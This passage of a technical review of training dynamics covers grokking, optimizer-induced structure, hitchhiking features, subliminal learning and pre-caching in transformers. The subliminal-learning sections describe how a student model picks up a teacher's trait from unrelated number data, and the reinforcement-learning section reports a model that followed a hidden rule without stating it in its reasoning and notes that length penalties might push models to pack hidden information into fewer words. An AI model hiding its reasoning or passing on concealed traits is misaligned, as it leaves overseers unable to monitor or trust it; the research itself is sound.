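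Ungrokking contradicts the first premise. The addition circuit still gave the right answer on every remaining training example, and the loss gradient strengthens any circuit that does so. Weight decay was the only part of the update that shrank its weights.

### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues called their explanation incomplete because networks sometimes grok without weight decay, though more slowly. Later experiments have made weight decay look less essential. According to *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), weight decay helps partly by preventing a numerical failure. Without it, grokking sometimes starts and then abruptly stops because rounding errors in the softmax turn the gradient to zero for many training examples.

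A network can grok even while its weight norm grows. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained a teacher network that grokked addition modulo 113, then trained a student on addition modulo 107 using both the correct answers and the teacher's output probabilities. The student was trained on only 20% of the pairs, which is below the critical size, yet it grokked without weight decay while its norm rose. Students without a teacher failed to grok at this size, with or without weight decay. Grokking therefore does not require a shrinking norm. The result is weaker evidence about circuit efficiency, because the teacher's probabilities carry information that ordinary answers lack.

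Generalization may not last without weight decay. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports networks that grokked and then stopped generalizing after about ten million steps on the original dataset. The circuit efficiency theory does not predict this, because it assumes weight decay and attributes ungrokking to a smaller dataset.

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the weight norm itself matters. After every step, they rescaled all the weights to hold the norm at a fixed multiple ρ of the norm at which the network normally groks. The network grokked at every norm they tested, but for ρ between 0.85 and 1.15, the time it took was proportional to e^(αρ), with α about 7.5. A 10% higher norm therefore roughly doubled the time. The relationship changed in networks with layer normalization, where the size of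 the weights no longer determines the size of the output.

Circuit efficiency is compatible with this result. If the norm is fixed, the penalty is constant, but moving weight from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one still raises the scores and so lowers the loss itself. The limit on the weights then favours the addition circuit, whether or not the weights shrink. This narrows the exception to the first premise, because a circuit that penalties help to build may also lower the loss.

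### One algorithm in more or fewer neurons

In the experiments so far, regularization affected which algorithm a network learned. Sager and colleagues found that the training rule can also determine how many neurons carry out the same algorithm. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLUs on addition modulo 31, using many combinations of optimizers and methods for computing each neuron's learning signal. With some combinations, the networks only memorized the training data. The networks that grokked all learned the same kind of algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, but the number of neurons that carried it out varied widely.

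To count the neurons in use, Sager and colleagues calculated

(Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²,

where aⱼ is the norm of the weights from neuron j to the next layer. The result is 256 if all the neurons have equally large outgoing weights, and 1 if only one neuron has any. Ordinary training with Adam gave an effective number of about 154 in the first hidden layer. About 84 neurons were nearly unused, with outgoing weights less than a tenth of the layer's average.

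In the main experiment, they rescaled the gradient of each neuron's incoming weights to the layer's average size before passing it to Adam, leaving its direction unchanged. The effective number of neurons, computed from outgoing weights, rose from about 154 to 254. Training loss stayed within a few percent of its original value, and test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. Using more neurons probably does not inherently reduce accuracy, because networks with 2,048 neurons per layer reached 99.8% with or without the rescaling. Outgoing weights exaggerate how evenly the neurons contribute. The same formula gives a rise from about 108 to 205 when applied to the effect of ablating each neuron.

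The cause is how Sager and colleagues applied weight decay. They used an older method that adds the decay to the gradient before Adam rescales it, whereas AdamW shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step. For a neuron with incoming weights w and gradient g, Adam then rescales g + λw, where λ is the decay strength. The rescaling gives even a neuron with a weak gradient a step of normal size, and if g is small compared with λw, that step mostly shrinks the neuron's weights. A neuron therefore stays in use only if its gradient is large relative to the decay term.

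Sager and colleagues tested this condition by rescaling the two terms separately. In the table, s is the factor that brings a neuron's gradient to the average size.

| Input to Adam | Effective neurons (of 256) | Nearly unused neurons | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| g + λw (ordinary training) | 155 | 84 | 99.5% |
| sg + λw (equalized gradient) | 254 | 0 | 97.6% |
| g + λw/s (rescaled decay) | 254 | 0 | 97.9% |
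| sg + sλw (original ratio kept) | 147 | 92 | 99.6% |

Equalizing the gradients made no difference when the decay changed in proportion, so the effect depends on the ratio of gradient to decay, not on the gradient's size. The gradient's size relative to the term also matters for ε, the small constant in Adam's denominator, and for decay on a trainable gain, a number that multiplies a neuron's input. For ε, though, keeping the original ratio removed only about half of the effect, so the ratio doesn't fully explain it.

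Results for other optimizers also divide according to this condition. Seven alternatives to Adam, all with the same kind of decay, gave effective numbers between about 120 and 157. An eighth, Nero, which rescales each neuron's gradient separately and uses no weight decay, gave about 252.

The effective number of neurons in use fell during the delay before grokking. Every run fitted the training set by epoch 100, when the network still used nearly all its neurons about equally. By the time test accuracy reached 95%, between epochs 1,250 and 1,500, the effective number had fallen to between 59% and 67% of the layer, and it changed little afterwards. The task did not require this drop. When Sager and colleagues switched a grokked network to equalized gradients, the effective number rose above 95% of the layer within 300 epochs, and test accuracy stayed above 98%.

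The same effect appeared in a language model with 30 million parameters, trained on short, simple stories. With Adam and the older form of weight decay, 24% of the neurons in the layers between attention layers were nearly unused. Matching each neuron's decay to the size of its gradient cut this to 1.3% and lowered the loss on new text from 1.378 to 1.367, so the original training rule had produced idle neurons and a slightly higher loss. AdamW did better still, with 0.9% of neurons nearly unused and a loss of 1.330. Since most developers use AdamW, this mechanism probably accounts for little of the idle structure in today's large models.

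### What the idle neurons are good for

A circuit spread over more neurons better withstands the removal of its most important ones. Sager and colleagues deleted neurons one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal did the most damage. Accuracy fell below 50% after 23 deletions in the ordinary network and after 61 in the equalized one. When they instead deleted the neurons with the smallest outgoing weights first, the ordinary network stayed above 90% accuracy with up to 62% of the layer removed, while the equalized network did so only up to 20%.

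After training on addition, the ordinary network learned subtraction, which uses the same frequencies, in 640 epochs. The equalized network took 1,540, slightly more than the 1,410 a new network needed. Much of the difference between the ordinary and equalized networks came from the idle neurons. In a separate set of runs, deleting them left addition intact but raised the time to learn subtraction from 652 to 1,204 epochs, about two thirds of the way to the equalized network's 1,480.

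The advantage is limited to tasks that combine the same frequencies in new ways. Neither network had a consistent lead on tasks that only relabel the sums, and both learned multiplication more slowly than a new network did. Spare neurons can therefore be useful later, but this does not explain why they exist, because subtraction was not part of the original training and its later benefit could not have affected the weights.

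### Special axes in the residual stream

Optimizers can also affect the internal structure of transformers. In many trained transformers, a few entries in the residual stream have values up to 20 times as large as any other. In theory, no single entry should have a special role. If one rotated the whole space, so that each new entry was a mixture of the old ones, and adjusted the weights that read from it and write to it, the model would compute exactly the same function.

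Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied these outliers in a model with 200 million parameters. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 outliers among the 1,280 entries of the residual stream. When they trained models with fixed random rotations wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream, the outliers in the stream disappeared and the loss stayed the same. When all the layers shared one rotation, outliers still formed inside the layers, in the axes where the weights operate. They ruled out rounding errors and layer normalization as the main cause and suspected Adam, but had not proved it.

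Adam is a plausible cause because it rescales each weight's gradient separately, so its steps depend on the choice of axes. At the start of training, Adam turns a gradient of (1, 0) into a step of about one learning rate along the first axis. In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (0.71, 0.71), so Adam moves about one learning rate along each axis, and the combined step is 41% longer. The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes a general test that rotates a network's parameters, trains it, and undoes the rotation. Plain stochastic gradient descent gives the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one.

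Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, tested whether the optimizer causes outlier activations. They measured outliers by kurtosis, which is about 3 for normally distributed values and higher when a few values are extreme. In a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters, training with Adam gave a kurtosis of 140, and training with plain stochastic gradient descent gave 3.2. The second model also predicted text much worse, so its lower kurtosis might have come from poorer training. They therefore built a version of Adam that rotates each gradient into random axes before rescaling it. Kurtosis fell to 3.0, while perplexity barely changed, from 26.6 to 26.8.

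However, the new optimizer worked only when combined with two changes to the model. The first was a softmax that lets an attention head attend to nothing, whereas the standard softmax forces its attention weights to sum to 1. The second was a normalization layer with a single scale for all entries. Kurtosis rose to 323 with the standard softmax and was 188 with standard layer normalization. Adam's axes are therefore one of several contributors to high kurtosis.

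*BERT Busters* (2021) reports that disabling a few outlier dimensions, less than 0.0001% of a model's parameters, badly disrupted finished models of the BERT family. A finished model may therefore depend on its outliers even though a model trained differently predicts text equally well without them. *S2D* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these two results, arguing that the directions with large values carry meaningful information and that only their extreme size is an artifact of the optimizer.

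*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam performs worse under some random rotations of the parameters. Adam's dependence on the axes may therefore help it lower the loss and produce the outliers as a side effect.

### Does regularization explain too much?

One could object that regularization can explain any structure if researchers decide what the optimizer favours only after seeing the result. They could say that it favours few neurons when a circuit is small and many when it is large, so no circuit could prove them wrong.

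The objection does not apply when researchers can measure the preference separately and change it while keeping the task the same. Varma and colleagues' theory would have failed if stronger weight decay had moved the point at which networks ungrok. Sager and colleagues' condition would have failed if equalized gradients had spread the circuit even with the original ratio of gradients to decay. In Kaul and colleagues' experiment, changing the optimizer alone did not remove the outliers, which did count partly against the simplest version of their hypothesis.

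Varma and colleagues suggest that grokking can occur without weight decay because gradient descent has some implicit regularization with a similar effect. This may be true, but we can't derive a prediction from it until someone specifies which solutions this regularization favors and how strongly.

A measurement that separates one set of training runs can fail on new ones. Sager and colleagues estimated how much weight each network still had in directions that barely affect its training outputs. Across nine training setups, at epoch 300, before any network had grokked, this amount was at most 22.0 in runs that later grokked and at least 27.7 in runs that never did. But when they varied the strength of weight decay under Adam, runs with an average of 31.3 also grokked. The leftover weight changed in the direction the theory predicts, but no single threshold predicted which runs would grok.

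Regularization is still mostly a guess as an explanation for the removable heads and layers of large language models. The pruning experiments cannot show which training rule, if any, made those parts expendable. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model to the same loss under different rules and count the removable parts in each version.

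## Features carried along by useful updates

Gradient descent can build structure that does not improve the loss even without a penalty or an unusual optimizer. An update changes many things in the network at once, and some of those changes may contribute nothing even though the update as a whole lowers the loss. The second premise, that a structure arises only if it lowers the loss, holds only if every change contributes.

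A hitchhiking feature is strengthened by updates to a useful feature. The two may share weights, or they may only tend to be active together, so hitchhiking is broader than circuit sharing. It can happen even when a network has enough dimensions to represent its features separately.

The term "hitchhiking" comes from genetics. In 1974, John Maynard Smith and John Haigh described how a gene variant with no benefit can spread through a population because it lies near a beneficial one on the same chromosome, so offspring usually inherit both. The analogy is loose, because gradient descent adjusts one network and has no population of competing variants. It also lacks recombination, the exchange of chromosome segments that eventually separates neighbouring genes. The nearest equivalent to recombination is a training example in which one feature is present and the other is absent. A slightly harmful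 gene variant can also hitchhike, whereas plain gradient descent with small steps stops increasing a weight once a further increase would raise the loss.

### How one update strengthens several features

For a single training example, gradient descent changes the weights W of a layer by

ΔW = −ηδxᵀ.

Here η is the learning rate, x is the list of inputs to the layer, and δ is the error signal, the rate at which the loss rises with each of the layer's outputs. The weight from input j to output i therefore changes by −ηδᵢxⱼ. The error signal for an output is the same for all of its inputs, so the changes to its weights differ only with the input values, regardless of which input mattered. If two inputs are both 1 and a third is 0, the first two weights change by the same amount and the third does not change.

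Over many examples, most of these incidental changes cancel out, because the weight on an input unrelated to the error goes up about as often as it goes down. The changes add up only if the input is regularly active alongside something useful.

Suppose a model predicts w1x1 + w2x2, and the correct answer is always x1. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.98. The loss is half the mean squared error. Feature 2 is useless in the sense that a model with only feature 1 can reach zero loss. The table shows training from zero weights with a learning rate of 0.1.

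| Steps | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.323 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.0047 |
| 346 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0013 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.0001 |

After 20 steps the weights are close to (0.5, 0.5), and only about 1% of the starting loss is left. The useless weight then fades slowly. After t steps it is about

w2 = ½(e^(−(1−ρ)ηt) − e^(−(1+ρ)ηt)),

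where ρ is the correlation. The sum of the weights approaches its final value at a rate of 1 + ρ, or 1.98, and the useless weight fades at a rate of 1 − ρ, or 0.02, which is 99 times slower. Only the rare examples in which the features differ push it down. If the correlation is exactly 1, there are no such examples, and the weights stay at (0.5, 0.5) forever.

Here, weight decay preserves a useless weight that the loss alone would eventually remove. With a decay strength of 0.1, training settles at weights of about 0.56 and 0.39, because decay evens out the weights, as in the earlier two-weight example.

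Feature 2 did lower the loss while it was growing, because at the start it was almost as good a predictor as feature 1. The example shows that training can build an unnecessary feature, but only a feature that grew without ever lowering the loss would fully refute the second premise.

### Properties that the task does not need

Trained networks often encode properties of the input that are irrelevant to their task. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied how much of this comes from training. They generated pictures of objects that varied in shape, texture and colour, with ten options for each, and trained two kinds of image classifier, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name just one of these properties. They then used probes to read the other two from each network's upper layers.

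The probes decoded all three properties better than chance even in untrained networks. After training, they decoded the unneeded properties less accurately, though still above chance. Most of the unneeded information was therefore there from the start, and training partly removed it.

Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether correlation strengthens an unneeded property. They made one property perfectly predict the label and varied how often a second one matched it, from 10% of images (no correlation) to 90%. The second property generally stayed as easy to read as in the untrained network or became harder to read, and only at 90% did it become slightly easier. They had expected it to become easier to read as the correlation rose. In these networks, an unneeded property was therefore carried along only when the correlation was very strong.

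The two-weight model splits the prediction equally between perfectly correlated features, but the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. Before training, the probes could also read colour best and texture worst. A small change to the two-weight model gives a similar result. If the features are still perfectly correlated but feature 2 is half as strong, its weight grows half as fast and multiplies an input half as large, so feature 2 contributes 20% of the prediction and feature 1 contributes 80%. In a task with binary inputs, Hermann and Lampinen's networks even preferred an easy feature that matched the label 80% of the time to a harder one that matched it 90% of the time. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that stochastic gradient descent has a preference of this kind in a simple nonlinear network.

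Results on the same binary task suggest a limit on what networks encode by accident. Probes could read the easy feature even when it didn't predict the label, but they could read the hard feature, which required combining several inputs, only when the network was using it. Simple information can pass through a network unused, but there was no sign that training had built a more complex computation that the network didn't use.

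Language experiments give similar evidence. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one version only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe of this network could still tell past from present in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Across four network designs and three grammatical properties, probe accuracy was at most 2.7 percentage points lower for networks trained on data where the property could not help than for networks trained on mixed data.

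Useful updates can't have carried tense along in the control networks, because tense never varied in their training data. Much of the information about tense came from word vectors that other researchers had already trained on a different task. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for tense in a network trained on all the data fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

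They also built an artificial task in which a network had to tell whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half the strings, and a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks did the task equally well but retained less information about the c, so spare capacity seems to affect how much irrelevant information survives. But an untrained network might also carry some trace of the letter, so the experiment does not show that training strengthened it.

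In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) give better evidence that training can strengthen a feature beyond what its own task needs. They trained a small network to report two independent properties of 32 binary inputs through separate outputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned both perfectly. In the last layer before the outputs, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in activations and the hard one for only about 5%, according to a later summary by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*.

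The network learned the easy property almost at once, but the easy property's share of the variance kept growing, and grew most while the network was getting better at the hard property. Updates for the hard property may therefore also have strengthened the easy one. The correlation mechanism above cannot explain this, since the two properties were independent in the data, and Lampinen and colleagues refer only to a "cooperative" pressure. The bias toward the easy property also depends on the setup. Training the hard property first narrowed the gap, and using Adam with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, produced a slight bias toward the hard property.

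Unused features can mislead even tests that intervene on a network. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. Suppose someone adds a neuron that records the gender of the subject but has no outgoing connections. A search for directions that control the output can combine this neuron with the model's real direction for singular and plural. Changing the combined direction according to gender then changes the verb, so the model appears to choose "is" or "are" by gender. Sutter and colleagues found such false features in real language models, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

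### Subliminal learning

The clearest case of hitchhiking is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. A student model picks up a trait from a teacher model by training on data unrelated to the trait. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct the teacher to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train the student on the remaining replies, without the instruction to love cats. The student may then name cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

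Cloud and colleagues proved that this must happen under certain conditions. The teacher and student start from the same weights, the teacher acquires its trait through one small gradient step, and the student takes one small step to imitate the teacher's outputs. Let Δ_T be the change in the teacher's weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student's loss is half the squared difference, its weights change by

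Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T.

The overlap between the two changes is Δ_T·Δ_S = η‖JΔ_T‖², which is never negative. The step therefore moves the student towards the teacher's trait, or at least not away from it, whatever inputs the student trains on. The proof requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, because J depends on the weights. As *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, the proof also applies only near that starting point and does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned.

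*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested what happens over many steps. It used one of Cloud and colleagues' experiments, in which the networks have ten outputs for recognizing handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits using only the first ten outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student never trained on images of digits, but it recognized 55.3% of them on average over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

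The gradient for matching the extra outputs aligned only slightly with the gradient for recognizing digits. The cosine between them was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Kitkana and Arora then repeated the training and, whenever the cosine was positive, removed the part of the update that would have improved digit recognition. Accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student's training loss curves looked the same as before.

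This contradicts the second premise. The ability to recognize digits arose during training, yet a student without it did the training task just as well. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) traces the effect to the hidden layers. Each output has its own final weights, but all of them depend on the same earlier layers, so training one set of outputs also changes the others. The result also shows that the gradient test for usefulness can mislead, because training on the extra outputs gave digit recognition positive support at most steps even though digit recognition did nothing to lower the loss.

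Kitkana and Arora tried a milder countermeasure, penalizing changes to the extra outputs during the first of five passes through the data and then phasing the penalty out. The penalty only delayed the transfer, so accuracy still reached 49.0%.

### How far the effect extends in language models

Researchers disagreed at first about when subliminal learning occurs in language models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. A student trained with the Qwen model's default instructions named the wolf in up to 50.4% of its answers when it saw those instructions again, but in no more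 than 13.1% when it saw none. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that the gradient contained a small, consistent push towards the trait, but that only adaptive optimizers such as Adam amplified it enough to matter.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that subliminal learning requires neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimizer. They produced it in Pythia-160M, a small open model, by training all the weights with plain stochastic gradient descent at a much higher learning rate. They also tested whether the teacher and student need the same starting point. As a control, they trained other students on numbers from a model without the teacher's animal preference. The table gives the share of runs in which the student was more likely than any control student to name the teacher's animal, and the typical gain in those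 runs.

| What the Pythia teacher and student shared | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, different initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

In Pythia, sharing initial weights makes transfer much stronger but is not required. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives conditions that guarantee transfer but does not rule it out under other conditions. In OLMo, another family of models, sharing the training text mattered slightly more than sharing the initial weights.

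Part of the signal is in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random numbers drawn with the same overall frequencies. Pythia students still acquired 40–92% of the original preference, but OLMo students acquired only 5–36%.

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models without a teacher to predict lists of uniformly random numbers. They estimated whether training on each number would push the model towards a particular animal, and changed the model's favourite animal by leaving the numbers that pushed the other way out of the loss. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between copies trained from different random seeds, so the link between a number and an animal is partly an accident of one network's weights.

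The trait is less clearly useless to the student in these experiments than in the digit experiment. Nief and colleagues suggest that a student can reproduce the teacher's unusual distribution of numbers either by learning it directly or by adopting the preference that produced it. In the second case, the preference lowers the training loss, so it is not a hitchhiker. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by repeating Kitkana and Arora's test on a language model, removing the part of each update that strengthens the preference and checking whether the student still predicts the numbers equally well.

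Regularization can strengthen the effect, according to the title of *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). In the two-feature example, weight decay preserved the useless weight. This is one way a penalty can favour incidental structure, though the cause in language models may be different.

### Reinforced reasoning that does no work

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers instead of scoring each token against a text. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. In the simplest version, the update after one answer is

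Δθ = η(R − b) Σ ∇ log p(token),

where R is the reward, b is a typical reward for comparison, and the sum runs over every token the model wrote. All the tokens get the same factor R − b. If the answer earns a high reward, the update makes all of the reasoning more likely, including parts that had no effect on the answer.

The blog post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that much of the reasoning in trained models is useless for this reason. According to the post, reasoning survives because it occurred alongside high reward during training, whether or not it caused the reward. But a passage that never affects the answer gets no push on average. Suppose half of all answers earn a reward of 1, the rest earn 0, and b is 0.5. If a phrase has no influence on the answer, it appears equally often in both groups, and the pushes of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel. In a small sample, they may not cancel. If the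 phrase occurs in four answers and three happen to earn the reward, it gets a net push of +1. Useless reasoning can therefore become more common by chance. It can also spread because it shares weights with useful reasoning, or it may have influenced the answer earlier in training and lost that role once the model learned to answer without it.

The post reports one direct test, on a model that Andy Arditi and colleagues had trained to judge loan applications. They rewarded the model for following a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. It learned the rule but often didn't mention it in its reasoning. When it reasoned first, it followed the rule 99.5% of the time. When Arditi forced it to answer immediately, it followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original instructions and 81.3% with instructions that asked only for a recommendation.

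The post concludes that the model mostly didn't need its reasoning and attributes the lower accuracy to the unfamiliar format. But if guessing gives 50%, the model kept only about half to two thirds of its advantage over guessing. Removing the reasoning may have caused part of the drop, and the test cannot separate that from the effect of the format.

A second result supports the claim about correlation. Arditi and colleagues compared how often the model mentioned the relevant attribute, such as income, before and after training. Mentions tended to increase if using the attribute had initially correlated with correct answers, and to decrease if it had correlated with wrong ones. For example, under a rule that approved only applicants with negative net income, a model that mentioned income would usually draw the wrong conclusion from it. Training could then favour irrelevant remarks about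 an applicant's education because they made that mistake less likely. Such remarks would be useful until the model learned the rule.

With a length penalty, each unnecessary token would reduce the reward. The post and a commenter both predict that this would remove most useless reasoning, but the post does not test it. The post suggests that a model trained with such a penalty would probably write no reasoning at all on the loan task. It advises against length penalties in general because they could encourage models to pack hidden information into fewer words.

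## Features that do not help predict the next token

Training scores a transformer only on its next-token predictions, yet transformers compute many features that an optimal next-token predictor would not need. Rofin and colleagues trace this to two properties of transformers. Attention gives later positions access to what the network computed at earlier ones, so training can build a feature at one position for use at another (pre-caching). The network also uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at some positions appears at others too (circuit sharing, a kind of hitchhiking).

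### Splitting the gradient into three parts

Take one position i in a text and let r be the network's activations there after some layer. Let L_j be the loss at position j, which is the surprise at token j + 1. For each position, Rofin and colleagues compute the gradient of L_j twice. G_j is the ordinary gradient, and H_j is the gradient with r treated as a constant, which leaves out every effect of the weights that passes through r. The full gradient is then the sum of three parts:

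direct = G_i − H_i

pre-cached = Σ (G_j − H_j), summed over all positions j after i

shared = Σ H_j, summed over all positions j.

The direct part is the effect of r on the next prediction, and the pre-cached part is its effect on all later predictions. The shared part is everything else. The split is exact because the H terms cancel in the sum, and because r cannot affect the loss at positions before i.

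Suppose a text has three tokens, and a single weight w sets how strongly the network computes some feature at every position. The predictions at positions 1 and 2 ignore the feature. At position 3, the network adds its own copy of the feature to the copy that attention fetches from position 2, and the sum should equal 1. The loss is

L_3 = ½(r_2 + r_3 − 1)²,

where r_2 and r_3 are both equal to w. If w is 0.2, the sum is 0.6 too low. Raising w increases both copies, so the ordinary gradient is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2. With r_2 treated as a constant, only r_3 can change, and the gradient is −0.6. For the feature at position 2, the direct part is therefore 0, the pre-cached part is −0.6 and the shared part is −0.6. Gradient descent raises w, and the feature grows at position 2 without helping the prediction there. It grows equally at position 1, where nothing ever reads it and the whole −1.2 is shared.

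### Blocking pre-caching and circuit sharing

Researchers can test how much each part matters by training a network without it. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, introduced myopic training, which blocks pre-caching. The network still reads earlier positions through attention, but no gradient flows from the loss at one position to the activations at earlier positions. In the three-token example, this removes the −0.6 that passes through r_2. The feature still appears at position 2 because position 3 trains the same weight.

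Rofin and colleagues use untied training to block circuit sharing. The network uses one set of weights up to a chosen position and a separate set after it. The later part can still use the earlier part's results, and gradients still flow back through attention. If the split falls between positions 2 and 3 in the example, position 2 has its own weight, whose gradient comes only from pre-caching. Combining untied and myopic training leaves that weight with no gradient, so the feature stays at its starting strength.

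Rofin and colleagues also developed a way to measure how much each part contributed to a feature during ordinary training. Let s be the strength of the feature at some point in training, as read by a linear probe, and s* its strength in the finished network. The mismatch between them is

R = ½(s − s*)².

The influence of a gradient part g on the mismatch R is ∇R·g, the rate at which gradient descent on g reduces R. With plain gradient descent and small steps, adding up the influences of all three parts over training and multiplying by the learning rate gives approximately the mismatch at the start. The method requires two identical training runs because the probe's direction is known only after the first. For Adam, Rofin and colleagues keep a separate running average of each gradient part but apply the same rescaling to all three, so the parts still add up to the actual step.

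They tested these methods on two artificial tasks with a vocabulary of three tokens. In Majority, a sequence starts with ten random tokens, then repeats the most frequent one ten times. In Conditioned Majority, the second half instead repeats the token that most often followed A in the first half. The feature of interest was "the most frequent token so far" in Majority and "the previous token is A" in Conditioned Majority. Neither feature helps predict the next token within the first half, because those tokens are random. The table shows average accuracy on the first token of the second half, over ten runs with two-layer transformers.

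| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 99% |
| Untied | 100% | 100% |
| Myopic | 100% | 76% |
| Myopic and untied | 96% | 76% |

In both tasks, blocking pre-caching and circuit sharing together during training made the feature hardest to decode with probes in the random half. Allowing either one made it easier to decode.

The two features still differ in how useful they are. To solve Conditioned Majority, the network's first layer has to mark the tokens that follow an A so that its second layer can count them. Myopic networks fail because they never learn to make these marks. In Majority, a single attention head can count all the tokens when the count is needed, so a running count at the fourth token is a by-product. The influence measurements are consistent with this. In the random half, the feature comes mostly from the shared part, and this changes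 at the tenth token, where the network first needs the count.

The measurements were less clear for Conditioned Majority. Pre-caching dominated in the untied networks, but ordinary networks showed no clear pattern. Rofin and colleagues suspect that these networks had learned a less robust shortcut instead of the expected circuit.

### Board squares in Othello

OthelloGPT, a transformer that predicts legal Othello moves, receives only lists of earlier moves as input, yet probes can read most of the board from its activations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that a linear probe classified squares as empty, holding a piece of the player to move, or holding an opponent's piece with 99% accuracy. Part of this task is easy because pieces never leave their squares and only change colour. But the probe also closed 92% of the gap between the accuracy of a baseline that ignores colour changes and perfect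 accuracy.

Other tests suggest that the network's representation of the board is weaker. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues took a model trained on Othello moves and retrained it to output the whole board. The boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. They also trained five types of network on new tasks, and the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. These results are consistent with the probe results, which show what information is present but not how a network generalizes from it.

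Rofin and colleagues explain both findings by separating useful squares from useless ones. They count an occupied square as useful if changing the colour of its piece would change the set of legal next moves. Probes decoded useful squares better than useless ones, and the gap grew in deeper layers. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the total influence of each gradient part over training.

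| Gradient part | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, as expected. The network still learns these squares because the influences of pre-caching and circuit sharing are positive, but it learns them less well because the direct influence is missing. Circuit sharing seems to contribute most, with an interval centered at about 6.4, compared with 1.8 for pre-caching. These figures come from a single training run and cover only the 16 central squares at every fourth move.

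It makes sense for a network trained on Othello to use the same circuits for all pieces, because the rule for when a piece changes colour is the same whether or not the piece matters for the next move. A network that tracked only the useful squares would need extra machinery to identify them.

A useless square often becomes useful a few moves later, but the network doesn't have to store it until then, because it could work out the board again from the list of moves. The positive pre-cached influence suggests that later positions do read some of the stored squares. The myopic version of OthelloGPT also supports this, since it predicted moves less well and probes could recover much less of the board from it. The stored useless squares are therefore probably a mixture of information that later positions use and copies that nothing reads.

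### Pre-caching or breadcrumbs

Researchers can often predict tokens several positions ahead from a language model's activations. Wu and colleagues proposed two explanations. The network may compute some features specifically for later use, which is called pre-caching, or the features that best predict the next token may also happen to be useful later, which is called the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

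They first built a task that a small network can solve only by pre-caching. Each position n receives a random number x_n. The correct output is usually x_n itself, but with probability p it is

sin(10x_{n−1}) + sin(10x_{n−2}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10}).

A two-layer transformer has trouble computing ten sines at once, so it does better by computing one at each position and adding them up when needed. Ordinary networks learned to do this, but myopic networks did not. With p = 1, the ordinary network's loss was 0.0074, while the myopic network's was 1.26, the same as always answering zero.

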